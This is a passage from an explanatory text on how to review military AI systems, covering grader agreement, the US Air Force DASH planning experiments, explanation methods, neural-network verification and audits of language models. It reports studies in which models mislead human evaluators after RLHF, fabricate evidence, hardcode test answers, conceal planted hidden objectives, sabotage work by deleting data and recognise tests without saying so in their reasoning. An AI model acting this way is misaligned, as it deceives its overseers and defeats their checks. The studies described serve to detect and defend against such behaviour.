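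Graders who share a marking scheme do not always agree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper on chat-based exams, collects evidence from education. In one study, 28 graders in computing education used the same marking scheme but showed almost no consistency with each other, and individual graders contradicted their own earlier marks. In the clinical exams for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one pass or fail result in 25.

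Reviewers therefore need to measure their own agreement. The plain percentage is misleading, since two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which the reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own overall acceptance rate but decided independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

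Suppose two officers judge 200 plans. Both accept 170, both reject 10, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 180 plans, so pₒ is 0.90. Each officer accepts 180 plans, or 90 per cent. By chance, both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the plans and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. Of the 30 plans that at least one officer rejects, both reject only 10, which is worrying in a review meant to catch bad plans.

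Kappa also depends on the proportion of plans the officers accept. If each officer had accepted half the plans, the same 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80, so kappas are comparable only between batches with similar acceptance rates. A high kappa does not guarantee correct verdicts, because officers with the same training may make the same mistakes.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared plans from software with plans from people in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The software was a planning aid for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. After the first experiment, the Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

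For the second experiment, in July, six companies and one military team had two weeks to build software that picks the best available weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), developers first watched crews work without software, and the final demonstrations then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, on speed, quantity and quality. Two of the companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

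In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the software's error rates matched people's. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and he said a single fix would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, far more than a crew could find and reject in an hour.

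Major General Robert Claude, another member of the programme, was more guarded that September. He said the software had written ten plans in about eight seconds, against three in 16 minutes for the human staff, but that not all of its plans were viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan in which the software chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy weather. A reviewer in a hurry could easily miss such an error. Ohlund spoke of a sixteen-fold gain in speed, but Claude's figures work out at about 400 times as many plans per minute.

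In the third experiment, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as moving aircraft to new bases. People took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account. The tools took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard.

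That comparison favours the software because it sets the best tool against human performance in general. Ohlund gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had about 20 pages of briefing documents and unclassified stand-ins for the real data. The developers of the best tool had reworked those documents so that their software could read them properly.

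The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of Claude's example, and organisers added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Henley also doesn't say how many plans the percentages cover, who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. The results support further work on planning tools, but they are weak evidence that any one tool's plans would fail only 3 per cent of the time in a real campaign. Ohlund himself said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

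Later experiments have so far added little information about quality. The Air Force held a larger one in May 2026 and was still analysing the data in July, according to *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026). In another sprint, Air Force Research Laboratory software assessed runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, which at least applied the same measure to both. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) gives no error rates for that sprint.

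### How reviewers go wrong

The answer key may be wrong. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tracks labelled harmless really show hostile aircraft. A perfect model would output "engage" for each of them, and the reviewers would record a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In one set of 300 tax problems, Xiao and Cai found that the program generating the reference answers had failed to replace negative amounts with zero, as instructed. Correcting this error changed 27 answers. In another test, they found 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels. Reviewers of the coastal model could easily run the same check by searching for tracks with the same measurements but different labels.

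People make mistakes on easy questions too. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test from questions that most people should find simple, and asked four people to answer each of 315 draft questions. Only 80 per cent of the individual answers were correct. A separate reviewer attributed nearly all the errors to the people answering and only a handful to faulty questions.

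Reviewers tire over long sessions. At one minute per track, a reviewer needs over 33 hours to judge 2,000 tracks. Shuffling the order keeps fatigue from affecting one model or type of aircraft more than the others. Organisers can also show some tracks twice, hours apart, to see whether the verdicts change.

Confident writing can also sway a reviewer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or flattering. Tone is still a poor guide to correctness in newer models. Kelly and colleagues had an AI judge label wrong answers from 18 recent models. The judge found expressions of doubt or alternative answers in 39 per cent of the failed cases for Anthropic's models, 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. It also classed 40 per cent of all failed cases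 as near misses, off by one or wrong in a single element, which are easy to overlook in an otherwise tidy answer.

### Learners that train on approval

These weaknesses do more damage when human approval is also the learner's reward. Reward hacking means earning a high reward or approval without doing the intended task. In a 2016 example, a boat in a computer game collected points by going round in circles and hitting the same target. Anyone watching could see that something was wrong, but reward hacking is harder to notice when it exploits a gap in what the watcher can see.

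In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A robot hand meant to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be holding it. People preferred the clips that looked like a grasp, and training made that behaviour more likely, which required no intention to deceive on the learner's part. The researchers added visual cues that helped people judge depth.

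Wen and colleagues tested for a similar effect in language models. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers build an automatic reward that imitates human judgements and then train the model to maximise it. One task was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer, and the other was to write computer programs. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared outputs from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, did not know which version of the model had produced it, and earned more for correct verdicts.

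Training raised evaluators' approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With a reward designed for the reading task, evaluators approved 65 per cent of wrong answers, up from 41 per cent. Their overall error rate rose from 43 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers.

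In a pilot study for the programming task, evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing only the two easiest of each problem's tests, which averaged 34. After training, more of the model's programs passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others, and the programs were harder to read. In the reading task, the trained model chose evidence selectively or made it up.

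The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. The programming reward was only a stand-in for human judgement. Still, the researchers used ordinary training methods and did nothing to encourage misleading outputs.

The coastal model learns from labels rather than a reviewer's approval, but a planning tool can be shaped by its reviewers' preferences. In the second DASH experiment, developers often sat beside battle managers and changed their software in response to comments. If the same managers later judged the plans, the tool might score well partly because its developers had learned what they liked. Reviewers should therefore be people whose opinions did not influence development, and they should use evidence that the reward did not cover. A plan could be run in a simulator with realistic weather, for example, and a second camera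 would have been enough to check the robot hand.

### One try or several

Testers often give a model one try at each case, which can hide unreliable behaviour. Kelly and colleagues arranged their final 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants and had each model answer every question six times. The five most reliable models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, with no errors in 16 tries. On this measure, the average for those five models fell to 86 per cent.

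For one question with *c* correct answers in six tries, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with five correct answers out of six scores 83 per cent on single tries but only 5/15, or 33 per cent, on this measure.

Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall on whole groups came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries. Failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others, so success on one version of a case is limited evidence about similar versions. The questions are harder for AI than everyday ones because the researchers kept only those that some model had already got wrong, and the exact percentages do not apply to military systems.

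*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar problem with longer tasks. Only 79 per cent of single test runs gave the same verdict in all three repetitions, although the models' average scores hardly changed. An average can therefore be reliable enough to rank two models even when the verdict on a single case is unreliable.

Replaying an identical track adds nothing for the frozen coastal model, so reviewers can vary the track slightly, for example by adding sensor noise or changing the speed by 1 per cent, and require a correct output for every variant. They should also score whole raids, because a model that gives the correct output for 99 per cent of aircraft, with independent errors, would handle a raid of twenty without a mistake only 82 per cent of the time.

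### Automated graders beside human ones

Testing a model repeatedly on the same questions multiplies the number of outputs to grade. Kelly and colleagues had 58,752 answers, which would take one person nearly 1,000 hours to grade at a minute each, so they had a language model compare each answer with a reference. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) describe the same mismatch in defence in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, where most AI needs many test points but people can run only a few cases. An automated grader can apply one rule to every output without tiring. For the coastal model, the grader can be a few lines of code that compare outputs with labels.

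A faulty scorer repeats its errors consistently. One that Xiao and Cai examined deleted decimal points from numbers, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly 26 million dollars. Fixing this raised the acceptance rates of three models by more than 80 percentage points each, with no change to their answers. Another gave full marks to replies that stated the right totals but reached the wrong decision about whether a budget was sufficient.

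Xiao and Cai found the second fault by writing replies whose correct grade they already knew. Reviewers can do the same before the main test, with plans that contain a planted error such as an infrared weapon under thick cloud. They should also have people grade a random sample of the real outputs without seeing the automated verdicts, and calculate kappa between the human and automated verdicts.

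The sample that people recheck has to include outputs that the grader accepted. Kelly and colleagues had a second AI model, from a different company, check the answers their grader had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3 per cent of them as possibly right. That check could not reveal wrong answers that the grader had accepted, which are the more dangerous mistakes in a military review. By the zero-failure rule, if people recheck 299 randomly chosen accepted plans and find no bad ones, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 accepted plans are bad.

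Agreement between two automated graders is weaker evidence, because they may have learned from similar data. Agreement also varies with the question. When Kelly and colleagues had two AI judges classify the causes of errors, the judges agreed on 84 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. They differed more on matters of degree, with one classing 40 per cent of failures as near misses and the other 32 per cent. For strike plans, software should check fuel, range and timing, and officers who score independently should judge whether the risk is unnecessary. Developers should not train the next version against the review's grader, because the learner may learn to produce outputs that score well but fail the task.

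## Examining the finished decision model

Two models can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose every hostile track in the coastal data comes from an exercise aircraft that flew from the same air base. One model might learn to respond to a fast, low approach towards the battery, and another to any aircraft coming from the direction of that base. If the independent test set has the same pattern, the two models will get similar scores, but the second would hold fire when a real attacker came in from the sea.

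The worse of two models can have the higher test score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The first learned from the original messages, including headers and authors' names, and got 94.0 per cent of the test messages right. The second learned from a version without many of those clues and got 88.6 per cent. On web pages about the same two subjects, where the clues were no help, the first got 57.3 per cent right and the second 69.0 per cent. The researchers showed people with no training in machine learning which words had most influenced each classifier's decisions on a handful of documents. Most picked the classifier that did better on the web pages.

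### Explanations of single decisions

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, explains one decision at a time. If the model's output for an airliner was "engage", the software would make thousands of copies of the track, each with some measurements changed or hidden, and run the model on all of them. It would then fit a simple weighted sum to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The reviewer would see a short list of the measurements that pushed the score up or down. With photographs, the software hides patches and reports which ones mattered. Other methods use the model's parameters to calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change the score, and display the results as a heat map.

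Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people spot one. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. Twenty-seven graduate students, all with some graduate training in machine learning, looked at ten of its predictions. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they had seen explanations that highlighted the snow, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

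The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because snow is plain to see and the ten examples included a mistake of each kind. The study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. It also didn't include a good classifier, so it couldn't show whether explanations make people distrust good models too.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test, with worse results, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to depend on an irrelevant cue: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Heat maps usually highlighted the tag in images that contained it, but they also tended to do so for models that did not use the tag. On images without the tag, the maps gave no reliable sign that the model was flawed. The blurred background was hard to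 detect even for someone who knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some participants knew that the classifier might depend on an irrelevant cue. The table gives the median rating for the flawed classifiers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Participants without a warning | Participants with a warning |
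|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts, such as "stripes" | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people less keen on the flawed classifiers, but no group clearly rejected them without a warning. With a warning, only the group given concept scores clearly rejected them, and those scores work only for concepts that somebody has thought to list. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more hopeful view, that some explanation methods may reveal unknown flaws, but notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare such methods.

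A reviewer who suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can test this more directly. To confirm that their flawed models were flawed, Adebayo and colleagues pasted the cue into images that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the answer switched to the class associated with the cue. They called a model flawed if more than 85 per cent of the answers switched, and sound if fewer than 10 per cent did. For the coastal model, a reviewer could take airliner tracks with a hold-fire output, rotate them so that the aircraft seem to come from the air base, and count the engage outputs. This needs no access to the parameters. Explanations are most useful before this test, for finding cues to check.

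### The most telling moments of a run

A policy trained by reinforcement learning may make thousands of choices in one simulated raid, most of them trivial. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that people cannot review a policy's behavior in every possible situation, so they need a small, well-chosen selection. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018, makes that selection automatically.

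It relies on a quantity that many reinforcement learners already estimate. Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the model takes action a in situation s and then follows its usual policy. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets out, the importance of a situation is the gap between the best and the worst action available:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose a lone drone appears at extreme range. Firing now has an expected total of 61 points and waiting has 60, so the moment's importance is the difference, 1. Later, a bomber is seconds from releasing its weapons. Firing now has an expected total of 70 points and waiting has 10, so the importance is 60. HIGHLIGHTS goes through the simulated runs and keeps a fixed number of moments, replacing the least important one whenever it finds a more important one. It also stores the events just before and after each moment, so the reviewer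 sees a short clip. Because the clips can all show much the same thing, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar one in the collection and keeps the more important of the two. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes alternatives, including summaries built from a policy's intermediate goals.

According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), HIGHLIGHTS helps people understand what a policy can do, but it can also make two policies of very different ability look alike. If both act sensibly in the most important moments, their clips will be similar, even if one wastes missiles the rest of the time. The paper proposes comparing an old version with a new one by summarizing the situations in which the two disagree.

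A more serious weakness for a safety review is that the importance figure comes from the learner's own estimates of reward. If the reward deducts nothing for shooting down an airliner, the only deduction for firing at one is for the missile used. The estimated rewards for firing and holding fire might then differ by only 2 points, and the reviewers would never see the clip they most need to see. They should therefore also select clips by their own rules, such as including every engage output for an aircraft with a civil code.

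### A readable copy of the policy

Another approach is to copy the network's behaviour into a form that people can read, such as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the distance below 12 kilometres?", that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani et al., 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that builds such a tree from a trained policy.

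If a tree is fitted only to recordings of what the network does, the copy will make small mistakes that lead it into situations the network never got into, which the recordings do not cover. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the simulated system, collects the situations it gets into, and looks up what the network would have done in each one. It adds these answers to the data, fits a new tree, and repeats. At the end it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

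VIPER also focuses training on situations where the choice of action matters most. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several cooperating or competing agents, gives each situation's weight as V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the expected reward under the network's own policy. A situation where the worst action would be disastrous therefore appears more often in the training data than one where any action will do. An earlier method, DAGGER, doesn't use this information. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAGGER's, though they still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

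*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER for growing trees with very many nodes. A reviewer can always trace the questions that led to one action, but nobody can keep a deep tree in mind and predict what it will do next.

The copy also differs from the original. If a tree agrees with the coastal network on 99 per cent of harmless aircraft, the network could still wrongly engage the other 1 in 100, which is ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000. The tree might engage none of them, so reviewers who examined only the tree would miss the network's errors. The surest remedy is to field the tree in place of the network, if it performs well enough. Otherwise, reviewers can use the tree to infer the network's likely rules and then check them on the network itself.

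### Proof over a range of inputs

Testing checks one input at a time, while formal verification tries to establish that a network behaves correctly for every input in a range. For the coastal model, the claim might be that the score stays below the engage threshold for every aircraft with a valid civil code that is above 3,000 metres, more than 20 kilometres away and flying at 100 to 300 metres per second. In symbols, with X as the range of inputs, f as the network and ψ as the required property, the claim is

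for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

Verification software looks for a counterexample, an input in the range that breaks the rule. If it can show that none exists, it has proved that the rule holds for every input in that range.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to calculate limits on the output by passing ranges of numbers through the network. In the paper's example, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. One node calculates x₁ + x₂, another calculates x₁ − x₂, and the output is their sum. The x₂ terms cancel, leaving 2x₁, so the output always lies between −2 and 2. The simplest software records only that each node lies between −2 and 2, so it calculates limits of −4 and 4 for the output. If the output is required to stay below 3, the network meets the requirement, but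 this software cannot prove it. Better tools account for the cancellation by keeping track of how each node depends on the original inputs.

A common kind of node, called a ReLU, is harder to analyze because it passes on positive numbers but turns negative ones into zero. When the range of possible inputs to the node includes both, the software has to use an approximation. If the resulting limits are too loose to give an answer, the software can split the problem into one case where the node's input is positive and one where it is negative, then do the same for other nodes. In principle this always produces an answer, but the number of cases can double with every split, so the software may run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample.

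A proof can mislead if the reader overlooks its conditions. The claim about civil codes does not cover an airliner with a failed transponder, and it holds only if the radar measured the height correctly. Conditions are harder to state for a camera, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show an airliner. Proofs about image models therefore usually show that small changes to one picture do not change the model's answer. Even a thousand such proofs, each for a different picture, do not show how the model will classify a new one.

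### From ACAS X to ACAS Xu

The collision-avoidance logic for aircraft shows how expert review and proof can work together. All large commercial aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision. A computer generates the logic for its designated successor, ACAS X. The developers describe mathematically how aircraft move and how uncertain the sensors are, and they assign penalties to collisions and alerts. The computer then works out which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation. Experts reviewed the resulting logic, and the developers adjusted the penalties in response and recomputed it. Adjusting a penalty, such as raising the one for needless alerts, can fix a fault throughout the logic, but, like retraining, it can also alter advice that the experts had been happy with.

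ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises on turns. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that its logic was a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes and takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

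Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. The networks accept any value in a continuous range, so simulation always leaves some inputs untested. Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, to search for violations of ten properties. It tries to repair inconsistent ReLU nodes one by one and splits a node into two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

| Required behaviour | Networks checked | Outcome |
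|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proof for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proof for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proof for all |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
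| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample |
| Four further checks of consistent advice, such as "strong right" for a nearby aircraft approaching from the left | 1 each | Proof for all |

In the 35 networks, the counterexamples came from a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The researchers later judged this bias acceptable, so the property had been too strict. The other counterexample exposed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, which simulations had also revealed and which retraining was to correct. In both cases the software showed only that a property did not hold, and people had to decide whether the network or the property was at fault.

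The proofs did not show that aircraft following the advice would avoid each other, which depends on how the aircraft respond over time. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work. They also proved that small changes in the inputs could not change the advice, but only around a few chosen points. At one of these points, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.025 in the network's scaled inputs would alter the advice, but found a change of up to 0.05 that did. They could prove such stability for all inputs at once only on smaller networks. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its safeguards kept the errors small but did not rule out a wrong answer. It was also slow, taking about 110 hours of computing for the 41 proofs of the first property, on networks that are tiny by present standards.

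### Verification tools in 2026

Engineers can now work through the ACAS Xu proofs in a tutorial for MathWorks' commercial software, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, which uses the freely available tool α,β-CROWN. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that this tool came first of 13 in the 2026 round of the annual contest. The contest problems now range from ACAS Xu to image classifiers, and the organisers still call neural network verification "an open problem".

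Rounding remains a difficulty because a verification tool and the computer that runs the network may round numbers differently, so an input very close to the threshold can break the rule on one and satisfy it on the other. In earlier years the contest allowed a small tolerance when it checked counterexamples, so the organisers could count both answers as correct when one tool proved a property and another refuted it. For 2026 they required the input to meet its conditions exactly and specified the software for running the network. Ladner and colleagues accept that borderline cases may still give different results on other systems. For a weapon, it would be sensible to ask for a proof that the score stays below the threshold by some margin, and to check any near misses on the computer that the battery will use.

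Memory also limits the size of network that can be checked. Vorobyov and Ilyushin checked a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 nodes, which took nearly 27 gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor. Splitting the calculation between two processors halved the memory each one needed, but in deeper networks it also made the bounds on the output much looser, so the check could prove less. Their other method of dividing the calculation left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent.

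The coastal model's track classifier is a reasonable candidate for proof because its input is a short list of measurements. Its camera model is a poor candidate, and a language model that writes strike plans is a worse one, because nobody can define a sound plan in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. In such cases, a programme may have to rely on runtime assurance, in which a simpler mechanism, small enough to verify, overrides the model at a safety limit.

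### Searching a language model for a planted objective

Language models raise a different worry, because their behaviour is so varied that a harmful tendency might appear only in circumstances that no reviewer thought to test. To study how well auditors can find such a tendency, researchers have deliberately planted one in a model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and then trained it further to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective searched for it, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*.

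An exercise like this needs expert teams and works only once, because afterwards everyone knows the answer, but automated auditors can repeat it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an auditor that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the test broader and harder. They built 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit it. An automated investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58.0 per cent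 with the best aid, which used another language model to write many varied scraps of text for the target model to continue, outside the usual conversation format.

Aids that read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points. Sometimes the investigator had the evidence but missed its meaning. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its activations pointed to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

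These rates affect how much reviewers can conclude from an audit that finds nothing. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a planning tool has a hidden tendency of this kind, and their audit would detect it 58 per cent of the time if it were there. If the audit never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. Across all the aids, the average success rate on the most difficult group of models was 22.2 per cent, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8 per cent.

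A human reviewer can find evidence of sabotage that an automated auditor's summaries miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results, and he classified all five models correctly. The auditor's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually marked the incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging obscured them among many instances of merely erratic behaviour. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

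The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so the audit shows only that this procedure can catch open sabotage. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones because, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, the brief extra training used to plant them changes a small and fairly readable part of the model.

### Turning activations into words

One recent aid tries to translate activations into English. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of a language model describes a set of activations, and another copy tries to rebuild them from that description alone. Both copies earn more reward the closer the rebuilt activations are to the originals. Anthropic tried the method on a model whose planted motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, auditors found the motive in 12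 to 15 per cent of attempts with the translations and in under 3 per cent without them.

The descriptions can be wrong, and some mentioned phrases that were not in the text the model had processed. A reviewer can catch that error by reading the text, but cannot check a description of the model's internal reasoning in the same way. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. How well such a tool works can also depend on whether it can compare the model with an earlier version. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tests tools both on a model's activations alone and on the difference between those activations and the ones the original model produced before the behaviour was planted. A reviewer can make that comparison only if the contract also provides the earlier version.

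*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three tools of this type on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, a language model explained a short function that picks a random number. The function's inputs were called "max" and "min" but were not used as a maximum and minimum, and the model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 tries. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 tries.

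Karvonen and colleagues gathered thousands of such cases and asked an AI predictor whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Access to the activation tools did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. The translation tool's output contained an explicit causal statement in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also note that anyone who can run the model can make the edit and observe the result instead of predicting it.

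### Written reasoning

Reviewers can read the intermediate steps that many language models write out before answering. These steps sometimes reveal a problem even when the output is correct. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tests, a supposed employee pressed a model to release another AI system without authorisation. The model checked the rules and correctly refused. But its written reasoning referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and to the possibility that refusing would give it more freedom to do so later.

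Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence. When Anthropic tested whether a model would take destructive actions while writing code, the activation translations showed signs in 16 per cent of cases that the model had recognised the situation as a test, but its written reasoning never mentioned this. In real use, the translations showed such signs in less than 1 per cent of cases. The reasoning can also leave out what caused an answer. Karvonen and colleagues found many behaviours in reasoning models whose causes were hard to predict even when the written steps were available. In general, written reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of how a model reaches its answers.

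Reviewers can still treat a model's written explanation as a claim to check, as they would a heat map or a readable tree. If a planning tool's explanation for selecting an infrared-guided weapon is that the sky over the target is clear, reviewers can change the forecast to thick cloud, keep everything else the same, and run the tool again several times. If it keeps selecting the infrared weapon, the stated reason did not decide the choice.

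## What the review can show about novel situations

The methods described so far test a model on situations that somebody recorded, simulated or thought of. The coastal battery will also meet other situations in service, and a test result applies to those only if they resemble the tested ones in every way that affects the model's output.

### The untested 5 per cent

Suppose the coastal model wrongly engaged 0.1 per cent of harmless aircraft in a large, well-run test. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the harmless aircraft it meets in service are of kinds the test left out, such as airships or airliners limping home on one engine. If q is the untested share, p the failure rate on tested kinds and u the unknown failure rate on untested kinds, then

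overall failure rate = (1 − q)p + qu

The tested kinds contribute 0.95 × 0.1 per cent, or 0.095 per cent. Nobody knows u, so the untested kinds can contribute anything from nothing to 5 per cent, and the overall rate could be as high as about 5.1 per cent. With 100 civil aircraft a day, the system could make anywhere from one wrongful engagement every ten days to five a day. More trials on familiar aircraft would hardly lower the upper limit, which would still be 5 per cent if p were zero. An authority that wanted an overall rate below 0.2 per cent, however the system handled the untested kinds, would have to keep the share of untested kinds to about 0.1 per cent.

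In peacetime, reviewers can estimate the share of aircraft that are of a new kind. If the next 2,995 aircraft recorded after the test set closed include none of a new kind, the zero-failure formula supports a claim that new kinds make up less than 1 in 1,000 of similar traffic, but it doesn't support that claim for wartime traffic. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue that even without an enemy, testers probably won't know how often each situation occurs, and that there are too many possible combinations of inputs, stored information, missions and actions to sample representatively. They conclude that testers need efficient ways to search for problems.

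Training data can also cover a setting that the tests miss. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many landscapes but field-tested only in temperate Europe. If its developers keep adjusting it to do well there, it may get worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical scenes. The paper presents this as a plausible case and reports no experiment on it, but it gives reviewers a reason to ask where each round of tuning took place.

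### Between the test points

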